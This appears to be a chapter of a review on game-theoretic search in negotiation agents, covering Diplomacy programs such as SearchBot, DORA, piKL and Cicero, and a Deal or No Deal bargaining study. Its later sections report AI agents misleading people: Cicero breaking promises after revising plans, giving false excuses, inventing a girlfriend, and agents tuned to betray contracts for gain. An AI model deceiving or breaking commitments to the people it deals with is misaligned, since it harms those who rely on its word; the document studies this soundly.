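Because the scores add up to 100%, the game as a whole is zero-sum. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so dealings between neighbours resemble a general-sum game. Diplomacy still differs from trade because an alliance creates no surplus for the seven players as a group, whereas the bicycle sale makes two people better off without hurting anyone.

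Many people also play a version without messages, called no-press Diplomacy, in which they can signal their intentions only through their orders. Most research on search in Diplomacy uses this version.

### Searching with a model of human play

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in one turn, so a program has to narrow them down before it can search. SearchBot, the 2020 agent of Gray and colleagues, did this with a neural network trained to imitate human players from 46,148 online games. For each player, it kept only the combinations to which the network gave the highest probabilities, usually five for every unit the player controlled.

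SearchBot then treated the current turn as a small game. To estimate the value of a set of orders, it used the imitation network to play everyone's next two or three rounds of moves and a second network to predict the final scores. It ran regret matching on this small game for 256 to 4,096 iterations, then played its own strategy from the result. This took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous no-press games on webDiplomacy.net and scored an average of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Regret matching worked well here without a theoretical guarantee, as it had for Pluribus.

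SearchBot's model of the other players came from human games. The same research group used its next agent to test whether a program could play without learning from such games.

### DORA, an agent trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely through self-play. On every turn of its training games, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium over a set of candidate moves, played it, and used the result to improve two networks, one that proposes moves and one that estimates how good a position is. To find moves that the first network would never propose, DORA also made small local changes to its candidates and kept any that did better. It used the same kind of one-turn search in its matches.

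The team first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum and therefore suits self-play. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the much harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its average over the 26 games was 78%. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat even its strongest version about 86% of the time.

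In the seven-player game, however, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11%, below the 14.3% that an equally good player would get. One SearchBot among six DORAs did even worse, scoring 1.1%, so DORA had not simply learned to play badly.

The team then trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random starting point. One copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. Each version had apparently learned to play well with copies of itself but very poorly with other agents, even those produced by the same training method.

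The rule that a support order must match the move it supports helps to explain this. Austria and Turkey might do equally well by attacking Galicia from Vienna or from Budapest, as long as both choose the same one. Either convention is an equilibrium when both players follow it, but the attack fails if they follow different ones. This is the ten-coin problem again, and Diplomacy players face it throughout the game. DORA could not have learned by searching more which convention its neighbours followed.

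It helped to start from networks trained on human games. A variant that did this, and kept drawing its candidate moves from those networks during self-play, scored 36% against six SearchBots. But the human games influenced only where training began and which moves the variant considered. When choosing among those moves, the search did not favor the ones familiar from human play.

### The piKL algorithm

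Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave the search such a reason. In their algorithm, piKL, each player i tries to maximise

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's strategy, π_−i stands for everyone else's strategies, and u_i is the expected payoff. The anchor policy τ_i is a network's prediction of what a person would do in the same position. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the strategy departs from the anchor:

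D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the player puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits.

To find strategies that fit together, the program repeats three steps for every player. In the simplest version, which later agents also used, round t works as follows:

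1. For each candidate move a, compute Q(a), the payoff it would bring on average if the others played their current strategies.
2. Compute a new strategy in which the probability of each move is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).
3. Blend it into the running average, so that the new strategy has weight 1/t and the old average has weight (t − 1)/t.

Suppose a player can choose between a fair move worth 5 and a greedy move worth 6, and people in this position choose the fair move 80% of the time. To keep the example simple, the other players' strategies stay fixed, so the payoffs don't change from round to round.

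| λ | Weight of fair move | Weight of greedy move | Probability of fair move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 · e^0.5 ≈ 1.32 | 0.2 · e^0.6 ≈ 0.36 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.8 · e^5 ≈ 118.7 | 0.2 · e^6 ≈ 80.7 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 · e^25 | 0.2 · e^30 | 3% |

The player does almost exactly what people usually do when λ is large, and nearly always chooses the move with the higher payoff when λ is small. If one move's payoff is λ higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are e (about 2.7) times what they are under the anchor.

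At λ = 1, the 60/40 mixture earns 5.40 on average, minus a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 5.30. Copying people exactly would earn 5.2 with no penalty. Always being greedy would earn 6, minus a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 4.39.

In a real game, the other players' strategies also change during the computation. If the neighbours expect the greedy move, they may defend against it, which lowers its payoff in the next round. The program therefore looks for strategies that are reasonable responses to each other and resemble how people play.

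Jacob and colleagues proved that the distance between piKL's strategies and the anchor has an upper bound proportional to 1/λ, even in general-sum games with many players. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games the result is close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error that grows with λ.

In their experiments, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves in no-press games about as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that network. This λ is large for Diplomacy, where payoffs run only from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.001, piKL scored slightly higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves better.

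Jacob and colleagues also filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. The imitation network averaged a score of 7.9% without search, 31.3% with ordinary regret matching added during play, and 32.9% with piKL. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding either kind of search. The 1.6-point difference between the two could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.7. Libratus also played better with search than without it. However, the opponents in this Diplomacy test were programs, and many of them were weak.

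### Different people, different λ

Using a single λ treats all players as equally attached to habit. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values in a version called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In every round of the computation, the program draws a random λ for each player, as though it did not know whether that player acts mainly from habit or from calculation.

Using a range of λ values matters most when a betrayal would bring a large gain. Suppose the greedy move in the example is worth 15 instead of 6. With λ fixed at 1, the predicted chance of the fair move falls to about 0.02%. If λ is equally likely to be 10, 1 or 0.2, the chance is about 20%, because a player with λ = 10 would still choose the fair move 60% of the time. A program that uses the range therefore prepares for both moves instead of relying entirely on its counterpart to notice and take the greedy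 one.

The agent plays with a low λ because it needs to respond well to people's habits rather than copy them, mistakes included. It still draws its own λ from the full range when computing the equilibrium, because the other players do not know how closely it follows human habits and will treat it like any other player.

In Bakhtin and colleagues' tests, the values for all players were equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and the agent acted on 0.0001. On the first turn it used higher values to make its openings as varied as human players'.

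The team also used DiL-piKL in self-play to train a new agent, Diplodocus. It learned what a position was worth if everyone continued to play well but in a recognisably human way, whereas DORA had learned what a position was worth if everyone continued to play like DORA. During self-play, DORA's moves drifted further from human ones, while one version of Diplodocus stayed close to human play as its scores rose.

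### The Diplodocus tournament

To test the agents against people, Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid the people by the hour rather than by results, to give them less reason to collude.

Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, called Low and High, trained with different ranges of λ. BRBot had learned a best response to the imitation network, and DORA was the self-play agent. The table gives their ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games, using a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the country played.

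| Participant | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA's result is the most informative. Like Diplodocus, DORA searched during play, and it had beaten top players in the two-player version. But against six people it scored slightly below average. The two agents differed in what they expected other players to do, and this affected their scores by about as much as the gap between an average player and an expert.

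The other gaps are less certain, with error margins too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. Diplodocus played no tournament games with search switched off, so the results do not show how much of its score came from search and how much from training.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Their comments on DORA fit its score better. One expert noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another found that it did not allow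 for vindictiveness and repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

One of the experts described a related weakness in Diplodocus-High. If another player declined an alliance it proposed, it often kept proposing the same one instead of looking for a different partner. An agent that did this in a negotiation could lose the deal.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game, including private conversations. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two main parts, a planner based on piKL and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The planner chooses what Cicero will try to achieve, and the language model writes messages to convey that plan.

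The planner starts from an anchor policy, which is a prediction of what each player will do. A network trained on human games makes this prediction from the board and the messages Cicero has seen. If England has just agreed to withdraw a fleet, the network assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal.

Because the talks are private, Cicero models the other players one at a time. According to the supplement to the same paper (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), it runs DiL-piKL between itself and each player using only the conversation the two share. Otherwise it might predict that France would react to a plan that only Austria had heard about. Cicero then combines the six predictions, adjusting for how other players may have coordinated in conversations it had no access to.

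Cicero next chooses the move a with the highest value of

u(a, π_−i) + λ · log τ(a),

where λ is only 0.003. The second term slightly favours moves that fit what Cicero has been saying, but a clearly better move will outweigh it.

The planner also chooses a move for Cicero to seek from the other player. It picks the move that helps Cicero most among those the player is reasonably likely to make, either because they fit the conversation or because they would benefit that player. Cicero is therefore unlikely to ask for a move that the player would never agree to.

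The researchers call the two moves together an intent, and the language model receives it along with the board and the conversation. If the intent has the other player supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, the model might write a request for that support. To train the model to write messages that match an intent, the researchers needed to know the plan behind each human message in its training data. They trained another model to infer the plan from the conversation, using data from which they had removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied.

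Before Cicero sends a message, several filters check it for nonsense, contradictions of Cicero's plan and strategic blunders. One filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts. If the expected results differ enough, it discards the three that would leave Cicero worst off. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version when time runs out.

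Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would gain from stopping. Cicero proposes a truce. If England accepts, the planner estimates an 85% chance that England's fleet will leave the Channel, and Cicero pulls back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, the planner estimates about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but also asks France to abandon two valuable positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because complying fully would leave it too exposed.

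When a player sends a message, Cicero estimates what people usually do after such a conversation and whether that player would gain by doing something else. It does not explicitly classify the message as a lie.

Giving the language model a plan also improved the messages. Two experts rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. They judged 83% of the messages consistent with Cicero's planned moves when the model received only the board and the conversation, and 93% when it also received the plan. The share they considered notably good rose from 29% to 37%.

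### Cicero's league results

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

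Comparing Cicero with its opponents somewhat overstates its margin. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so when one player averages 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player gets. SearchBot and Diplodocus achieved similar ratios without messages, although against different opponents and under different conditions. Cicero's result shows that a searching agent can compete with people when they are free to talk, but it doesn't show that talking made the agent stronger.

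The score also reflects the performance of the whole system. Cicero did not play in the league without its planner, so nobody can say how many of the 25.8 points came from search. The score does not measure whether Cicero kept its word or whether its messages persuaded anyone.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and the team informed the players after the experiment. Brown and colleagues expected disclosure to bias people for or against cooperating with Cicero. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. A company's negotiating agent may have to disclose that it is a program, and Cicero's results do not show how people would treat it if it did.

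### What the Diplomacy agents needed

Cicero learned from 125,261 online games, all played on the same map under the same rules. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. Few firms have records of even a thousand comparable negotiations that include what each side said, what it wanted and how well it did. DORA shows what can happen to an otherwise similar agent trained without human data.

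The Diplomacy agents also knew exactly what everyone was playing for. A program can use the rules to calculate where every unit will end up after a set of orders, and the supply centres to calculate the scores. It therefore knows the value of each outcome to a rival, even though the rival's plans are hidden. None of these agents had to find out what an outcome was worth to someone else, which is a large part of negotiating the bicycle sale because the buyer does not know the seller's reservation price.

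Conversations in the league were short because each negotiation turn lasted only five minutes. Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans or made factual errors about the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped it get away with this, since people in a hurry make similar mistakes. They expect longer, more detailed discussions of plans to be harder.

Perhaps the most important gap for business use is that Cicero modeled how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect the relationship with the other player over the rest of the game. Its proposals for later turns came from a network that imitates people, not from the planner. It also could not plan to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal information at the right moment, because its intents consisted only of moves.

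Players in the league could not see each other's usernames, so Cicero could not carry a reputation from one game to the next. By contrast, a supplier who deals with the same customer every month would remember a broken promise well beyond a single deal.

### Later agents built on language models

More recent Diplomacy agents rely more heavily on large language models, and most of the evidence about them comes from games between programs. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the earlier work. It trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time in no-press games, so the model does not have to compare the huge number of possible combinations. The training examples came from games played by an older imitation network. The team ran piKL on those games to estimate how good each move was, then trained the language model to favour the better ones.

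Without searching during play, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8% in a pool of programs. DipLLM also won more than an equal share of its games against six copies of Cicero that did search, and took 10–20% of Cicero's time per turn. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

DipLLM played without search, so these results are not evidence for search during play. But they don't show that search is unnecessary, because the model learned from estimates that piKL supplied. It scored 9.9% against six copies of the older network before that training and 29.4% afterwards. A small experiment suggested that search during play would improve it further. DipLLM exchanged no messages, and the team did not test it against people.

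Other projects let general-purpose language models play the full game with messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for this. Each model keeps a private diary, a list of goals and a label for every other player, from "enemy" to "ally". After negotiating, it records which moves it agreed to and whether it intends to make them. It then uses these notes to choose its orders, rather than computing an equilibrium. The games measure how language models perform against each other, not against human players.

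Conversation does not always help such models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for planning and social reasoning, had language models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest planners tested, held far fewer supply centres when the players could talk, while some other models did about as well or slightly better. The study found that almost all of the messages matched the models' stated objectives, but that most of the models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. Newer models may do better.

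*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language models in Diplomacy focus more on who wins than on the conversations. It compares the tactics that people and models use in their messages, which can reveal differences that a final score does not show, but this cannot replace a tournament. For agents that search, Cicero's 40 games remain the main test against people who could reply to the agent's messages.

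## Promises, lies and persuasion in Diplomacy messages

Cicero's scores show that it could win against people, but not whether those people could rely on what it told them. Diplomacy is convenient for studying this because researchers can compare players' written promises with the orders they submit minutes later, which everyone can see.

### How an accurate message became a broken promise

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted Cicero to be as honest as possible, which is partly why they had it write messages to fit its planned move. But a message had to fit the plan only when Cicero wrote it, because Cicero revised the plan after every message.

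Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, tells Russia that it will stay out of Galicia, and plans to do so. Turkey then offers to support an attack there. The planner now assigns the attack a higher value, so Cicero attacks. The message was accurate when Russia received it, but Russia left a border undefended because of a promise that Cicero then broke. Cicero's design does not require it to tell Russia that the plan has changed.

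The filter for strategically harmful drafts even tended to block a warning to Russia, since revealing a planned attack would usually lower Cicero's expected result. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it planned to attack them, because the filter rejected all the honest drafts. After a move that annoyed an ally, it would often apologise and claim that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse the first time and kept working with Cicero. A filter that compared messages with planned moves could not catch the false excuse, because the excuse described no move.

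The language model also sometimes contradicted the plan outright. In five games between people and an early version of Cicero, annotators found 20 such messages among 1,013. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, the filter for these contradictions caught 65% of them but also discarded 24% of the other messages. At those rates, about one in a hundred messages that reached players would still contradict the plan, or roughly one per game.

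An agent can also mislead people without sending messages. Zijlstra played Austria in a no-press game against Diplodocus, which moved into one of his home centres and then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical benefit. When he took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

### Matching messages to moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and human players broke their word and how often they changed each other's minds. To translate messages into intended moves, annotators first labelled 8,878 utterances from human games in a notation that records who intends to do what, and where. About half expressed no intention about moves, and only 598 gave every detail, since players can see the board and leave a lot unsaid. The team then trained a parser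 to do this labelling automatically. It scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, so it still made many mistakes.

They defined the two things they wanted to count as follows:

- **Broken commitment:** the sender says they will make a move, and the move is not in their final orders.
- **Persuasion:** the recipient makes a move that the sender suggested and that was not in the recipient's plans before the talks.

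Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees and then attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment. The researchers asked human players to enter provisional orders before each round of talks to establish what they had planned. For Cicero, they recorded the planner's intended move.

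Neither definition refers to motives. Changing plans for a good reason and forgetting to mention it counts as breaking a commitment, but misleading an ally with vague hints does not.

### Cicero talking to copies of itself

The team first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three wrote normally in 60 games, exchanged only information about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the remaining 60.

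Cicero gained far more from a good starting position than from sending meaningful messages. The best message condition, which was limited to game actions, added 0.2 supply centres per player compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6).

Conversation may matter more in games with people. The copies of Cicero shared a planner and a model of human habits, so they could probably predict each other fairly well without exchanging messages. A person and Cicero would have more to learn from each other's messages. These games also do not measure what search contributed, because every copy searched during play.

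### Twenty-four games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Players had ten minutes to talk each turn. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs, and they guessed which ones. They also labelled the messages they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked the ones they received as truthful or not.

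A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games. Copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

People admitted lying in 273 messages to Cicero, about 5% of those they sent it, and in 45 messages to each other, about 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all 7,395 human messages. They suggest that people lied more to Cicero in the belief that it did not hold grudges.

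People also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. This is weak evidence that Cicero lied, because people were poor at spotting lies. Among the messages between people, they suspected 162 but correctly identified only five of the 45 lies. Software might do better. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

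The automatic comparison of messages with moves gave a different picture from the players' suspicions:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The middle column is less reliable than it looks. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and considered 28 of them lies. The detector caught 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms, so only about half of its detections were correct. It also missed false offers of alliance, because it looked only for specific moves.

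Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did, which lowers its rate per message. The detector flagged about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people, per player per game. The data therefore suggest that Cicero broke specific promises about as often as people did. *Democratizing Diplomacy* avoids the effect of message count by measuring broken promises as a share of promises made. In its games between language models that did not search, larger models were not clearly more reliable than smaller ones.

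The persuasion detector was right about 81% of the time. Cicero and people tried to persuade equally often, in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero may have argued badly, or players may have ignored advice from opponents they had recognised as programs, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

It is also uncertain how well players recognised Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players' F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. This score combines the share of "program" guesses that were correct with the share of programs found. But in a game with three people, a player could score 0.80 by calling every opponent a program. People who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is some evidence of real skill. In a survey after the games, only 29% of responses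 agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

Nobody told players in the 2022 league which games included a program, and none of their messages during play suggested that they suspected one. An agent that passes as human when nobody is looking for it may be detected once people know it could be there.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that Cicero's design ruled out intentional backstabbing but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and called it an expert liar in *AI Deception*.

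The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. Cicero's developers tried to make each message match the plan behind it. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of its effect on other players, but accepts that its developers built it to be honest.

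In the most serious example in the transcripts, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany for Germany to move to the North Sea. It then promised England that it would support England there. After that, it told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero had made the plan with Germany before it reassured England.

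*We need to talk about Cicero* examines the same exchange and notes that the plan could technically have changed before each message and then changed back, but rejects this as an absurd way to think about honesty. The message to England could also have been one of the contradictions that the filter missed. The transcript does not include the plan behind that message, and without it there is no way to tell whether Cicero planned the lie in advance. But England received a false assurance, and Cicero did not correct it even when its next message to Germany referred to it.

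A change of plan more plausibly explains some of the other cases. Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack first. This may have been close to the truth, since the planner did predict other players' attacks. But the language model received only the planned moves, not the reasons for them, so its explanation isn't evidence of why Cicero attacked.

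The last example is a plain falsehood. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. A simpler explanation, based on the developers' supplement, is that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

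Park and colleagues selected their examples, so the examples show that Cicero could mislead people but not how often it did. Jonathan May, who worked on the study of the 24 games, criticizes Cicero more broadly. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he calls its messages over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. His claim is hard to reconcile with the developers' test, in which experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan, or with the low rate of broken commitments in his own study.

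On this evidence, Cicero's messages usually matched its plans when it sent them, but the plans were not stable enough for other players to rely on. It behaved much like a bicycle seller who sincerely promises to hold a bicycle until Friday, then sells it on Thursday to someone who offers more. Calling Cicero "largely honest" acknowledges this sincerity but omits whether it kept its promises, which is what mattered to the other players.

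Adam Lerer, another of the developers, explained that they abandoned deliberate lying partly because Cicero could not estimate how much a lie would damage later cooperation. The search ignored how messages affected later relationships, so Cicero also had difficulty estimating the consequences of breaking a promise.

### Agents that sign, break and enforce agreements

Another way to make promises reliable is to change what happens when someone breaks them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using Diplomacy games played only by programs, which made formal agreements instead of chatting. All the programs searched during play by sampling possible moves and simulating the next turn.

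Some programs could agree on peace, which meant staying out of each other's territory for a turn. Others could agree on the exact orders that both would submit. Both kinds simulated the next turn under possible agreements and used the Nash product to look for deals that were good for both sides.

At first, the agreements were binding. Programs that could make peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often as programs that could not negotiate, and those that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. All the programs chose their moves with the same algorithm, so the gain came from negotiation. This is good evidence that game-theoretic search can find useful deals, at least among programs that share a precise contract language.

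Binding agreements also removed the need for trust, because once a program had signed one, the software eliminated every move that would break it. In ordinary trade, courts and escrow services reduce the need for trust, but they cost money and do not prevent every breach.

The researchers then allowed programs to break contracts. One type signed a contract, assumed its partner would keep it, and searched for its own best move, including moves the contract prohibited. These programs won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

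Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some programs stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

V_i − α · V_j,

where V_i is the punisher's estimated chance of winning, V_j is the offender's, and α was 1. Suppose one move gives the punisher a 30% chance and the offender 25%, while another gives them 28% and 15%. The scores are 0.05 and 0.13, so the punisher chooses the second move and gives up two percentage points of its own chance to cost the offender ten. When punishers outnumbered offenders, the offenders won less often than the punishers.

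Kramár and colleagues also tuned a program to choose the best time to betray six punishers. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the punishers had little power left to retaliate. Under peace agreements, it kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. With agreements on exact orders, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often. In the games where it broke a peace agreement, it did so at turn 82 of 101 on average and won 53.1% of the time.

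The threat of punishment made nearly all promises reliable without an outside enforcer. But punishing also hurts the punisher, and a program that keeps learning might stop doing it and leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is close to an equilibrium but not at one. The threat also depended on every breach being obvious, since the contracts specified moves and everyone could see the orders. A buyer whose supplier delivers slightly worse goods may not know whether the supplier broke the agreement.

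### From Diplomacy to ordinary dealings

The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and players expect it. Someone who lies in the game may be honest when selling a bicycle, where a lie could be illegal and would offend most people. The rates of lying in these games are therefore weak evidence of how often people would lie to a commercial agent.

Time pressure could affect the results in either direction. It helps an agent that contradicts itself, but it may hurt one that would be a good long-term partner, because people have little time to build an understanding with it. League players were anonymous, so a betrayal had no consequences in later games.

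The weakness in Cicero's promises is more likely to carry over, because it comes from Cicero's design rather than the rules of Diplomacy. An agent that recalculates its plan after every message, without telling the people who relied on the old one, could mislead suppliers in the same way. Its developers could make earlier promises limit its later plans, much as the binding contracts did, but the agent would then sometimes have to turn down a better offer.

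## A bargaining trial of tree search with paid participants

The Diplomacy agents could calculate what every outcome was worth to their rivals, but negotiators usually have to guess. Guessing well is most of the skill in Deal or No Deal, a small bargaining game in which an agreed split takes effect immediately, so nobody can break a promise. Li, Lanctot and colleagues used the game in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025), the most direct test so far of search in bargaining with people. They adapted the search method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and trained their agents without any records of human negotiation. Then they paid people to bargain with the agents. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic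 Reinforcement Learning*.

### One game of Deal or No Deal

Two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the full set is always worth ten points to each player. They alternate for up to ten turns in total, either accepting the latest proposal or making a new one. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls, and the players value them as follows.

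| Player | Book | Each hat | Each ball | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Hats are worthless to B, so A should get both. If A takes only the hats, A gets 6 points and B gets 10. The Nash product is then 60, the highest of any split. Moving one ball from B to A changes the points to 7 and 8. This is more equal, but the product falls to 56 and the total from 16 to 15. If A cared only about their own points, they would also ask for all three balls, which would give A 9 points and B 4.

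Neither player can see the other's values. With this pool, the rules allow 14 sets of values for B, and A has to work out from B's offers which are likely. If B asks for the book and all the balls, A might conclude that B doesn't care about hats, which is true in only four of the 14 sets. But B might like hats and be giving them up as a concession. What A can infer from an offer therefore depends on how B bargains, which A doesn't know either.

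The pools and values came from 6,796 instances that Mike Lewis and colleagues published in 2017 to train programs to haggle in English. The game is too large to write out in full. The pool in the example allows 24 proposals on every turn, and Li and colleagues estimate that the first player has about 13 trillion information states.

### Planning a single offer

Li and colleagues' search algorithm, Generative Best Response, uses three neural networks. One suggests promising moves, another estimates how good a position is, and the third predicts the counterpart's values from the agent's own values and the offers so far. The third network learns from training games, where the counterpart's true values are available afterwards.

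To choose a move, the program simulates 300 ways in which the negotiation could continue. Each simulation works like this:

1. The third network supplies one possible set of values for the counterpart, such as 4, 0 and 2.
2. The program draws a bargaining strategy for the counterpart from the strategies it met in training, favouring those that fit the offers so far.
3. It plays the negotiation forward. The drawn strategy makes the counterpart's moves, and a formula picks the agent's.
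4. When it reaches a position it has not tried before, it stops and uses the second network's estimate. If the negotiation ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
5. It records the result for each of the agent's moves along the way.

The agent then makes the move it has tried most often. This procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The tree consists of the positions tried so far, and it grows fastest where the results look good.

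The formula in step 3 picks the move a with the highest value of

W(a)/N(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1).

W(a)/N(a) is the move's average result, N(a) is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries in this position, p(a) is the probability that the first network gives the move, and c is a constant. Suppose two offers have p = 0.5 each and c is 20, the setting for agents that maximise their own points. The program has tried the first offer 49 times, with an average of 6 points, and the second 15 times, with an average of 4. The first scores 6 + 1.6 = 7.6 and the second 4 + 5 = 9, so the program tries the second again. As the number of tries grows, the bonus for moves it has tried less often shrinks, and the program relies more on the averages.

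Step 2 uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, so the agent can adapt within a single negotiation. Suppose that half of the strategies met in training are tough and half are mild, and that tough ones open by demanding everything of value to them 80% of the time and mild ones 20% of the time. After such an opening, the chance that the counterpart is tough rises from 50% to 80%, and most of the simulations will have a tough counterpart.

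However, the agent can adapt only to strategies it has already encountered. Diplodocus based its predictions about other players on human games, but this agent bases them entirely on other programs. It will therefore treat a person as one of those programs even if the person bargains like none of them.

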